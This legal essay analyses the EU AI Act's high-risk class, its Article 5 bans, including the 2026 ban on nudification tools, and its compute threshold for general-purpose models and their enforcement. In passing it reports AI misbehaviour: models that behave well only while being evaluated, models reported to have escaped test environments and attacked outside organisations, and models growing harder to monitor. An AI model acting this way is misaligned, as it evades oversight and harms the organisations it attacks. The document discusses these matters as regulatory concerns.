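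The ranking tool illustrates both objections. If its provider could prove that the tool treats women and older applicants more fairly than the recruiters it assists, that would be a strong reason to want employers to use it, but it would not change the tool's class. The class is also the same whether a customer uses the tool to fill a Saturday job or to choose airline pilots.

The high-risk label does not take a tool off the market, which weakens the objection about benefits. A benefit that outweighs the risk is a good reason not to ban a tool, but a much weaker reason not to test it or keep records. Under Article 7, the Commission must also consider a system's likely benefits when it decides whether to add a use to Annex III, but it does this for a whole type of use and never for one provider's tool.

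The objection about closed categories is stronger. The Commission may add uses to the list only if they fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already there. It may also remove uses, or add and modify exceptions. All of these changes require a formal legal act, so they can correct a badly drawn category but cannot help with a single unusual case. Ebers himself thinks the Act contains the tools to bring it closer to a real risk-based approach, so his argument is more about how to apply the law than about scrapping it.

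### How far the duties bend

The Act's duties for high-risk systems are less uniform than the charge assumes. Article 8 applies the requirements in light of each system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks of its own system, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Human oversight must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Accuracy must reach an "appropriate" level, which the Act does not define.

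The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are flexible standards, so the burden varies considerably. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants for a bakery can identify fewer risks, run fewer tests and write shorter instructions than the provider of one that does so for a multinational. Providers of recruitment tools also check their own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need assessment by an outside body.

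Other adjustments depend on the provider's size. Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as testing, data handling and incident reports, with effort proportionate to the size of the organisation. The European Parliament and Council extended some of the relief for small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that official category. Both groups may use a simplified form for technical documentation. Small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked enterprises may also run a simplified quality system, which only the smallest firms could do before.

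However, a provider's size is a poor guide to the danger its system poses. A start-up with ten employees may sell its ranking tool to more employers than a large software company does. Relief based on size makes compliance more affordable, but it does not match the duties to the risk. The legislators seem to have recognised this, because Article 17 also requires every provider to keep the degree of rigour needed to comply with the Act.

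A provider can adjust how much it does under each duty, but it cannot drop a duty. A bakery tool still needs risk management, logs, documentation, instructions, oversight measures and an entry in the database, even if each is brief. How much flexibility providers have also depends on how authorities and courts interpret words like "appropriate". If they come to expect equally long documentation from every provider, most of this flexibility will disappear in practice. Nobody can tell yet whether they will, because the duties have not started to apply.

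### Limiting specific duties for products

The new Article 2(13) does allow whole duties to be removed, but only for systems classified as high-risk through the product route. If a product-safety law already protects people at least as well as an AI Act requirement, the Commission may limit that requirement for the systems concerned. This power covers most of the main duties, including risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and quality management. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions by 2 August 2027, and it may not lower the overall level of protection.

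This is the Act's most precise mechanism for separating one duty from the rest. But it is meant to remove duplication, and it does not lighten the duties on a product that is merely less dangerous than others in its class. A medical device maker could be spared a second risk-management process because device law already requires one. The maker of a harmless tool for ranking job applicants gets no relief, because Annex III systems are outside the mechanism's scope and no product-safety law covers recruitment software.

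The legislators went further for machinery, moving the EU's machinery law to a different section of Annex I so that most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council want these requirements to give a consistent level of protection, so the change looks more like a transfer to another law than a removal from the high-risk class.

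### Powers once a system is on sale

Besides the duties before sale, the law has four provisions that govern what officials can do afterwards. They depend on the high-risk label to different degrees.

Article 79 is the broadest, covering any AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, whatever its class. An authority with good reason to suspect such a danger must evaluate the system, and if the system does not comply with the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Because the Act imposes almost no duties on minimal-risk systems, an authority can investigate one and still have no ground for an order under this article.

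Article 82 lets the authority require a company to remove the danger a high-risk system poses, even when the system complies with the Act. This is close to a true residual power, but it gives the authority no added power over systems outside the high-risk class.

Under Article 80, an authority can challenge a provider's claim to an exemption. If the authority decides that the filing tool is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission, it can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the tool to get around the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake can therefore correct it first, which is how Ayres and Braithwaite would want an agency to begin. But the authority cannot require human oversight and records without the other high-risk duties, because it has only two classes to choose from.

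Article 99 provides for graduated sanctions. The maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, and now small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two. There is no minimum fine, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate, and whether the company cooperated. Under the amended article, national penalty rules may also include warnings and non-monetary measures.

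The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, has an even wider range of enforcement options for the systems it supervises itself. These include many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and a ranking tool could be one. The European Parliament and Council gave the office power to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and to accept commitments and make them binding. It can also order specific measures, impose fines, and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. If it finds a breach, it must say so in a formal decision, but it "may" decide whether to add a fine. In the tobacco case, the judges disagreed over whether the FDA had any such choice.

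A provider that breaks a high-risk duty may face anything from a warning to the removal of its system from the market, so the criticism that the high-risk label is all-or-nothing is mostly wrong about enforcement.

### What remains foreclosed

The charge is right about the duties themselves. For example, no authority can excuse the provider of a marginal ranking tool from keeping logs, even if the tool has proved harmless. It can be lenient about the penalty, but the duty remains. Article 46 allows temporary authorisations before the usual assessment, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The Act has no intermediate set of duties between the filing tool's two obligations and the ranking tool's full set. The over-response is moderate, however, because a provider with little risk to manage can do less to meet each duty.

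The gap for systems outside the high-risk class is narrower but harder to close. Physical danger is the smaller problem, because the EU's general product safety law applies to consumer products whatever their AI class, and the AI Act's preamble describes that law as a safety net. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation also lets authorities act against products that threaten users' health or safety, with measures that include warnings to users, conditions on sale and withdrawal.

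The high-risk label can leave a gap, however, when the harm is to fundamental rights. The European Commission places a tool outside Annex III if job-seekers use it to rank vacancies by fit and only they see the results. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to the same people is high-risk. Suppose the first tool steadily steers women towards lower-paid jobs. An authority could evaluate it under Article 79, but it would probably find no breach of the AI Act and could not use Article 82. A data protection authority or an equality body might still act under its own laws, but the officials who specialise in AI could not order the provider to test the tool for bias. The Commission could close the gap by adding the tool to the employment list, if it judged the risk to be as serious as that of the uses already there.

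### Why legislators postponed the duties

The Omnibus entered into force six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for the product route by a year, to 2 August 2028. One possible explanation, by analogy with the saccharin ban that Congress kept postponing, is that the high-risk duties form an indivisible package that was too burdensome to impose and could only be postponed as a whole.

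The European Parliament and Council blame missing harmonised standards, late guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching duty, so it does not have to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means.

The record on standards supports this account. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's research service, and the standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. The Commission's original proposal for the delay, from November 2025, also supports this account. Under it, the duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards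 and other support were ready, and no later than the dates now in force. Legislators would have had little reason to tie the duties to standards if their real objection had been that the duties were too heavy.

But missing standards explain only part of what the legislators postponed. Standards are voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in other ways, at greater cost and with less certainty. Some of the duties need no standard. Article 26 requires an employer that uses a high-risk ranking tool to tell applicants so. One sentence in the job advertisement would be enough, yet this duty is also postponed until December 2027. The same delay applies to the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some companies must carry out before using certain systems. They need a questionnaire for this more than a technical standard. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,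 reports that the Commission is still consulting on a draft template until January 2027.

The legislators were legally free to separate these duties and let the duty to inform applicants start on time. The Act's timetable already sets different dates for different chapters and even single articles, and in the same regulation the legislators separated machinery from other products and created the power to limit duties one by one. One practical obstacle was that employers would have had to know which tools were high-risk, and the Commission had published only a draft answer by then. Time was probably another obstacle, since the Council approved the text on 29 June, barely a month before the deadline.

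The evidence therefore suggests that missing standards and guidance were the reason for the delay, while the duties seem to have been treated as one block for convenience. If the combined burden of the duties had been the main concern, the legislators would probably also have shortened the list of uses in Annex III, which they left unchanged.

The delay will still have some lasting effects. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that one unit lawfully on sale before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public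 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

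## Can a list of banned AI practices contain degrees?

Under the AI Act, a provider can sell a high-risk system if it meets duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, but meeting such duties does not make a practice prohibited by Article 5 lawful. Most of the bans cover both sale and use, so they bind the company that makes a tool as well as the employer or shop that uses it.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not extend to prohibited practices, and a tool exempt from the high-risk label can still fall under a ban.

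The sanctions are still graded. A breach of Article 5 carries the Act's highest maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but authorities set the actual amount by the same criteria as for other breaches. A ban therefore removes one middle option, conditional permission to sell a product. The other degrees are in the wording that determines what each ban covers.

### Three kinds of degree

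The ban on manipulation leaves the most to judgment. The European Commission divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
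4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

"Materially", "appreciably", "significant" and "reasonably likely" are matters of degree. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards a more expensive kettle does not meet the fourth condition, whatever techniques it uses. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone can meet all four.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because those techniques earn them better ratings during training. For example, it writes that the ban may cover a system that recognises when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards, if significant harm is reasonably likely. Deceiving testers is not enough by itself, because the ban's other conditions still apply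 and the deception must also distort a decision that leads to the harm.

Safeguards can also affect whether a system falls under this ban, although the text of the ban does not mention them. In the Commission's view, a generative model that sometimes states falsehoods may not count as deceptive if its provider has told users about the problem and built in safeguards, and if the model is not intended or used for sensitive areas such as health or elections. Safeguards can help a provider show that its system does not manipulate people, but they do not excuse manipulation.

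The ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools has an exception for medical or safety reasons. An official has to interpret those words, but neither the tool's accuracy nor the staff's consent creates another exception. The Act does not count physical states such as pain or tiredness as emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that monitors lorry drivers for drowsiness.

The same emotion-recognition software can be legal in a market research laboratory and illegal in a call centre. Its provider may not know where each customer uses it. The Commission expects the provider to exclude the banned use in its terms, and to act if it learns that a customer is breaking them.

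The ban on live facial recognition by police comes closest to a licensing system. It covers "real-time remote biometric identification", in which software compares the faces of people in a public place with a database as they pass. Police may use this technology only to search for missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent specific threats such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious offences.

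Even for those purposes, a national law must first allow the practice. The police must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case, they may start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the results. They must also notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

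The authorising body can therefore decide case by case, and the police must confine each use to the necessary time, place and people. The police can get permission through these safeguards. The provider doesn't need permission, because this ban covers only use.

### What happens to a near miss

An AI system that narrowly avoids a ban is usually classified as high-risk. The European Commission expects this for most systems that fall under an exception, and it gives examples of high-risk scoring systems that do not meet every condition of the social scoring ban.

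| Banned practice | Near miss | What usually applies to the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work | Doing so for medical or safety reasons | High-risk duties |
| Live facial recognition by police | An authorised search for a missing child | High-risk duties and the conditions of the authorisation |
| Social scoring | Ordinary credit scoring | High-risk duties |
| Predicting crime from personality alone | Helping an officer assess facts linked to a crime | High-risk duties |
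| Manipulation that causes significant harm | Manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm | Consumer law, and high-risk duties only if the use is on the Annex III list |

In the first four rows, the high-risk class supplies the intermediate measures that the ban lacks. It often does not in the last row, because Annex III lists few uses defined by their influence on people's behaviour.

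The original bans have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027. The delay has also left a temporary gap in the rules for high-risk uses that are not banned. Until the duties start, an employer that relies on the safety exception must tell staff that it is using emotion recognition, but the AI Act requires little else of it. Data protection and employment law have to provide most of the protection.

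### The bans added in 2026

The Digital Omnibus added the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material that took effect on 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

The European Parliament and Council said they made the change because of the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude image. They described these images as sexual violence, mainly against women. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP) responsible for steering the Omnibus through Parliament, led the push for the ban on intimate images, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

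MEPs have been targets themselves. After the Omnibus became law, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for such material. They found 50 MEPs "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six women MEPs. But only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app beside the politician's portrait or biography. Many of the other results were old search entries whose content might have disappeared or never existed.

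#### How Article 5(1a) works

A ban on any system able to produce such images would have reached most powerful image generators. The European Parliament and Council therefore wrote a separate test into Article 5(1a), which runs as follows for providers:

1. Is the banned output the system's intended purpose? If so, the provider may not sell it.
2. If not, do the system's design, training, capabilities or functions make the output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", without significant technical modification? If they do not, the ban does not apply.
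3. If they do, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that people observe or report? With such safeguards the provider may sell it. Without them it may not.

An app that advertises "undress anyone" fails at the first step. A tool that only removes the background from holiday photos passes at the second. If a general image generator produces a nude picture of a named colleague whenever a user asks, it reaches the third step, where its legality depends on its safeguards.

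The test for users, whom the Act calls deployers, is simpler. The ban covers them only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. This includes someone who tricks a well-protected generator into producing it, but not someone who produces a prohibited image by accident or a designer who makes furniture catalogues with a badly protected generator.

Private individuals are a harder case because the Act does not impose deployers' obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says that criminal activity never counts as purely personal. National criminal law may therefore determine whether the ban covers a teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image and shows it to nobody.

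#### A ban with a standard inside it

Contrary to the usual logic of Article 5, the third step lets the provider of a general image generator make its product lawful by adding safeguards. If an authority finds them inadequate, the provider can improve them and return to the market. In effect, the provider has a duty to install safeguards, and a breach carries the fines that go with a ban. Only a product made for the banned purpose cannot be made lawful this way, but even a tool for making intimate images can be lawful if it reliably collects and proves the consent of the adults it depicts.

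The standard makes the ban much broader. A rule based on purpose alone would not have covered general tools, and the maker of a nudification app could have tried to avoid it by calling the app a photo editor. Under the third step, the provider's description of its product does not alone decide whether the ban applies.

But providers lose certainty. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. The preamble's test is softer, since measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. If users make ten million attempts to undress someone and a filter stops 99.9% of them, 10,000 images still get through. Neither passage gives a figure by which a provider could judge whether that filter is good enough. And because the state of the art advances, safeguards that were adequate at launch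 may be inadequate two years later, even if the product has not changed.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot repair copies already on other people's computers. The legislators accepted this and require only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. The developer may also avoid the ban if users need a "significant technical modification" to produce the material, but the Act does not define the phrase. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit images probably qualifies. It is less clear whether installing a small add-on that somebody else trained does. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models and gateway sites too.

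The draft guidelines that the Commission published on 2 December may settle some of these questions. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The ban on intimate images also has a fairly sharp boundary, because it covers only realistic depictions of sexual activity or exposed intimate parts. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini may humiliate her, but it is outside the ban if it exposes no intimate parts. A change to an existing nude photograph, such as a new background, is also outside the ban if it does not increase the exposure. These cases generally do not count as high-risk either, because Annex III has no heading for them. The victim would have to rely on data protection law or on national rights to privacy and to one's own image.

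The ban on child sexual abuse material has its own exception for conduct that national law treats as legitimate. The European Parliament and Council give the examples of police investigations and safeguard tests in which testers try to make a system produce such material. Without such an exception, a provider could hardly test whether it complied with the ban.

### The first days of enforcement

National authorities and the AI Office enforce the new bans. Victims and organisations can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A lenient authority therefore cannot guarantee that a provider will escape a lawsuit.

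On the day the bans took effect, the Commission sent requests for information under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which people find nudification apps, what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading.

A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but the obstacles were already known. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls enforcement of Article 5 in general "highly fragmented and decentralized". European Parliament President Roberta Metsola had already urged member states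 in October to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026).

The ban also applies to the tools and does little about images that already exist. Shultz and colleagues point out that American and British rules require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

### Should a ban be absolute?

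One reason to ban a practice outright is that it violates human dignity, so its benefits should not count. The European Commission takes this view of Article 5 when it writes that the listed practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". The argument fits the ban on fake intimate images well, because a user's enjoyment of a fake nude is no reason to allow it. That ban also doesn't apply when the person shown has consented, and consent is what separates a violation from a private choice. The argument fits live facial recognition less well, because legislators allowed police to use it to find missing children and so must have weighed its benefits.

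Deterrence is a more practical reason for a ban. A company may treat the fine for a missed duty as a business expense, but it cannot plan a business around a product it is not allowed to sell. A ban also helps intermediaries, because an app store can remove an app that advertises nudification without examining its risk management. However, a heavy fine does little to deter an anonymous operator outside the EU who expects never to pay it. The bans will therefore probably change the behaviour of large AI companies and app stores more than that of the sites that host most of the images.

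Supporters can also argue that a ban protects regulators from bargaining. An official who may approve a product on conditions can be talked into weak ones, particularly by a company that knows far more about the product. An absolute ban leaves nothing to negotiate. But companies can still bargain when a ban contains a standard. If a ban on nudification requires image generators to have adequate filters, for example, a provider can argue that its filter is adequate.

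The main objection to absolute bans is that they prohibit harmless or useful practices. Suppose a call centre wants software that notices when employees are distressed after abusive calls and offers them a break, and all the employees agree. Unless the scheme qualifies as medical or safety-related, it is illegal, however well it works. Defenders of the ban can reply that employees are rarely free to refuse their employer, so an exception for consent would soon make the ban ineffective. This is a good argument against a consent exception, but it doesn't explain why an independent authority shouldn't be able to approve a particular scheme, as a court can with live facial recognition.

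Over-breadth is a weaker objection to the 2026 bans. The European Parliament and Council call them "closely tailored", and the text largely supports that description. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish depictions, consensual images or medical uses, and providers of general tools need only have reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Another objection is that severe bans invite narrow readings. The European Commission itself concludes that the scope of the bans in Article 5 "should be interpreted narrowly", because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. This principle resembles the reluctance of juries to convict when they find a penalty excessive. Judges can also apply a severe rule to the letter, as they did with the Delaney Clause, but they found no vague term in that clause that would have allowed an exception, and Article 5 contains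 many vague terms.

However, the Commission has not always read the bans narrowly. It applies them to manipulation that no human intended, and it expects providers to guard against foreseeable misuse even where the original bans do not mention safeguards. Narrow reading is also less unusual than it sounds, since lawyers commonly read provisions with heavy penalties strictly. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. If the court does read the bans narrowly, the loss will be small for emotion recognition and credit scoring, where the high-risk duties will eventually apply instead. It will be larger for manipulation and fake images, where the Act has much less to replace a ban.

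## What follows when an AI model crosses the European compute threshold?

The AI Act's bans and high-risk list both depend on what an AI system is for. That approach doesn't suit a general-purpose model, because the same model may rank job applicants, write software and answer medical questions. The Act therefore classifies these models by capability, using training compute as a proxy. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must test it, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but does not need permission to sell it.

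### From a number to a classification

A general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" in either of two situations. It may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^25 FLOP presumption concerns the first of these, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page makes clear. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure:

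1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the provider does not substantiate those arguments well enough, the Commission must reject them, and the model keeps its classification.
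4. The Commission may also designate a model that nobody notified, or one below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.
5. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

The two-week notification period can begin before training does, since a company usually knows how large a run it is planning. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a provider must be that the run will exceed the threshold.

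A provider can rebut the classification, but only on narrow grounds. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. A company would have a case if it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP on poor data and got a model far weaker than the current leaders, but probably not if it only promised to choose its customers carefully. Article 52 does not suspend the duties while the Commission considers the argument. It also limits the right to a reassessment after six months to providers whose models the Commission designated, so a company whose rebuttal fails has no equivalent right under that article.

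For models below the compute threshold, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII. The list in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. An older European Commission questions-and-answers page also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon, calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive. The Commission could in principle designate a fairly small model because banks and hospitals across Europe rely on it.

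Individual models can therefore move across the line in either direction on their merits, unlike the tools on the high-risk list.

### Working out training compute

A provider can estimate its compute from the hardware it used or from the size of the model and its training data. For the second method, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments the provider trains it on. The factor of six is approximate. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

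Two models trained on 15 trillion tokens each land on different sides of the line:

| | 70 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Share of the threshold | 63% | 108% |

With that much data, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The formula also reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In that example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

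Using the hardware method, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would therefore take roughly a thousand such chips a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

The formula covers only the main training run, known as pre-training. The Act's preamble also counts compute that a provider uses before release to make synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model (adjust it with further training). A model with 105 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses 9.45 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training, so an extra 6% from these activities would put it over the threshold.

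Officials mostly have to rely on the provider's own figure. Erben and colleagues discuss ways to check it, including comparing estimates from different methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters of chips. They also point out that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures. In a "mixture of experts" model, for example, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so using the total parameter count in the formula would greatly overstate the compute.

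### What the two providers owe

Both example models are general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold for that class, 10^23 FLOP, which applies to models that generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is less strict than the higher one because the Commission calls it an "indicative criterion" and allows exceptions in unusual cases. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its provider used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

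The duties beyond that class come from Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full:

| Duty | 70 billion parameters | 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for officials and for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | Yes |
| A copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | Yes |
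| Evaluating the model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No | Yes |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks across the EU | No | Yes |
| Recording and reporting serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | Yes |

The last five duties take effect all at once. The provider of a model with 112 billion parameters has all of them, while the provider of a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the same data has none unless the model qualifies on other grounds. The change is greatest for a company that releases its model openly, because crossing the threshold also ends its exemption from the documentation duties.

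A business that adapts someone else's model is not usually subject to these rules. It normally becomes a provider itself only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the larger example model, that means more than 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary customisation needs.

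### How far the duties can be adjusted

Article 55 is flexible in much the same way as the high-risk duties. Cybersecurity must be "adequate", evaluations must reflect the state of the art, and the provider must mitigate "possible" systemic risks, though the Act prescribes no particular measure for doing so. The provider may show compliance by following a code of practice until a European standard is available. Otherwise it must show the Commission that it has its own adequate means of complying.

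The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025, spells out these duties in its safety and security chapter. The provider writes a framework that sets out which risks it will examine and when it will treat a risk as unacceptable. The depth of the work depends on the model. If a provider can show that a new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, it may do less and need not bring in outside evaluators. Deadlines for reporting incidents also vary, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

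The 120-billion-parameter model and a model trained with a hundred times as much compute carry the same label, but the second provider would have far more to test and guard against. The provider of the smaller model still can't drop any of the duties. It must run evaluations, even if they quickly show that the model can do little harm, and have a way of reporting incidents. The excess burden is therefore modest, and a successful rebuttal of the classification removes it completely.

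### From a question to a recall

The Commission alone enforces these rules, through its AI Office. The consolidated texts on the European Commission's *Article 91*, European Commission's *Article 92*, European Commission's *Article 93* and European Commission's *Article 101* pages give it a range of measures:

| Measure | What the Commission may do | Which general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Talk to the provider before a formal request | All |
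| Information request | Demand documents and other information needed to check compliance | All |
| Evaluation | Test the model, with access to its source code if needed, or appoint experts to do so | All, to check compliance; only those with systemic risk, to investigate systemic risks |
| Mitigation | Request safety measures after an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk | Those whose evaluation raises that concern |
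| Market measures | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | All, "where necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | All |

The Commission's demands under Articles 91 to 93 are called "requests", but it can fine a provider that ignores one. It can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or gives misleading answers. There is no minimum fine, and in setting the amount the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made. If, during dialogue with the Commission, the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

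This range closely resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Its middle layers matter because thousands of European businesses may depend on a leading model, which would make a recall very hard to order.

Article 93 leaves a gap in the middle of the Commission's range of responses. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with the duties shared by all providers of general-purpose models, but that clause omits the Article 55 duties, which cover models with systemic risk. If the provider of such a model has poor cybersecurity, the Commission can accept a voluntary commitment, fine the provider, or ask it to restrict the model. To request a specific repair, however, the Commission seems to need an evaluation that raises serious concern about a systemic risk. This extra step applies to the models for which a quick repair matters most.

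The 70-billion-parameter model falls below the compute threshold, so its provider has lighter duties, but the Commission may still request information about the model and evaluate its compliance. The text on market measures does not mention the systemic-risk class, so those measures may also be available, although the Court of Justice might find a recall hard to justify if the provider had met all its duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the scientific panel can also warn the AI Office about any general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. If the concern proves serious, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk and impose the full set of duties. The main difference below the threshold is therefore delay, because nobody has to look for systemic risks in the model until the Commission acts.

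### The first four months of enforcement

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that from then on a provider could be fined merely for refusing an information request.

The Commission first used the powers in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the details in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected those models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It did not write to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied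 with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that providers should get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

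In October, the Commission sent both companies another set of questions after judging the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Uuk writes that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

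The Commission could open a formal investigation in December or January, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Officially, the Commission has only made requests and is still assessing the replies.

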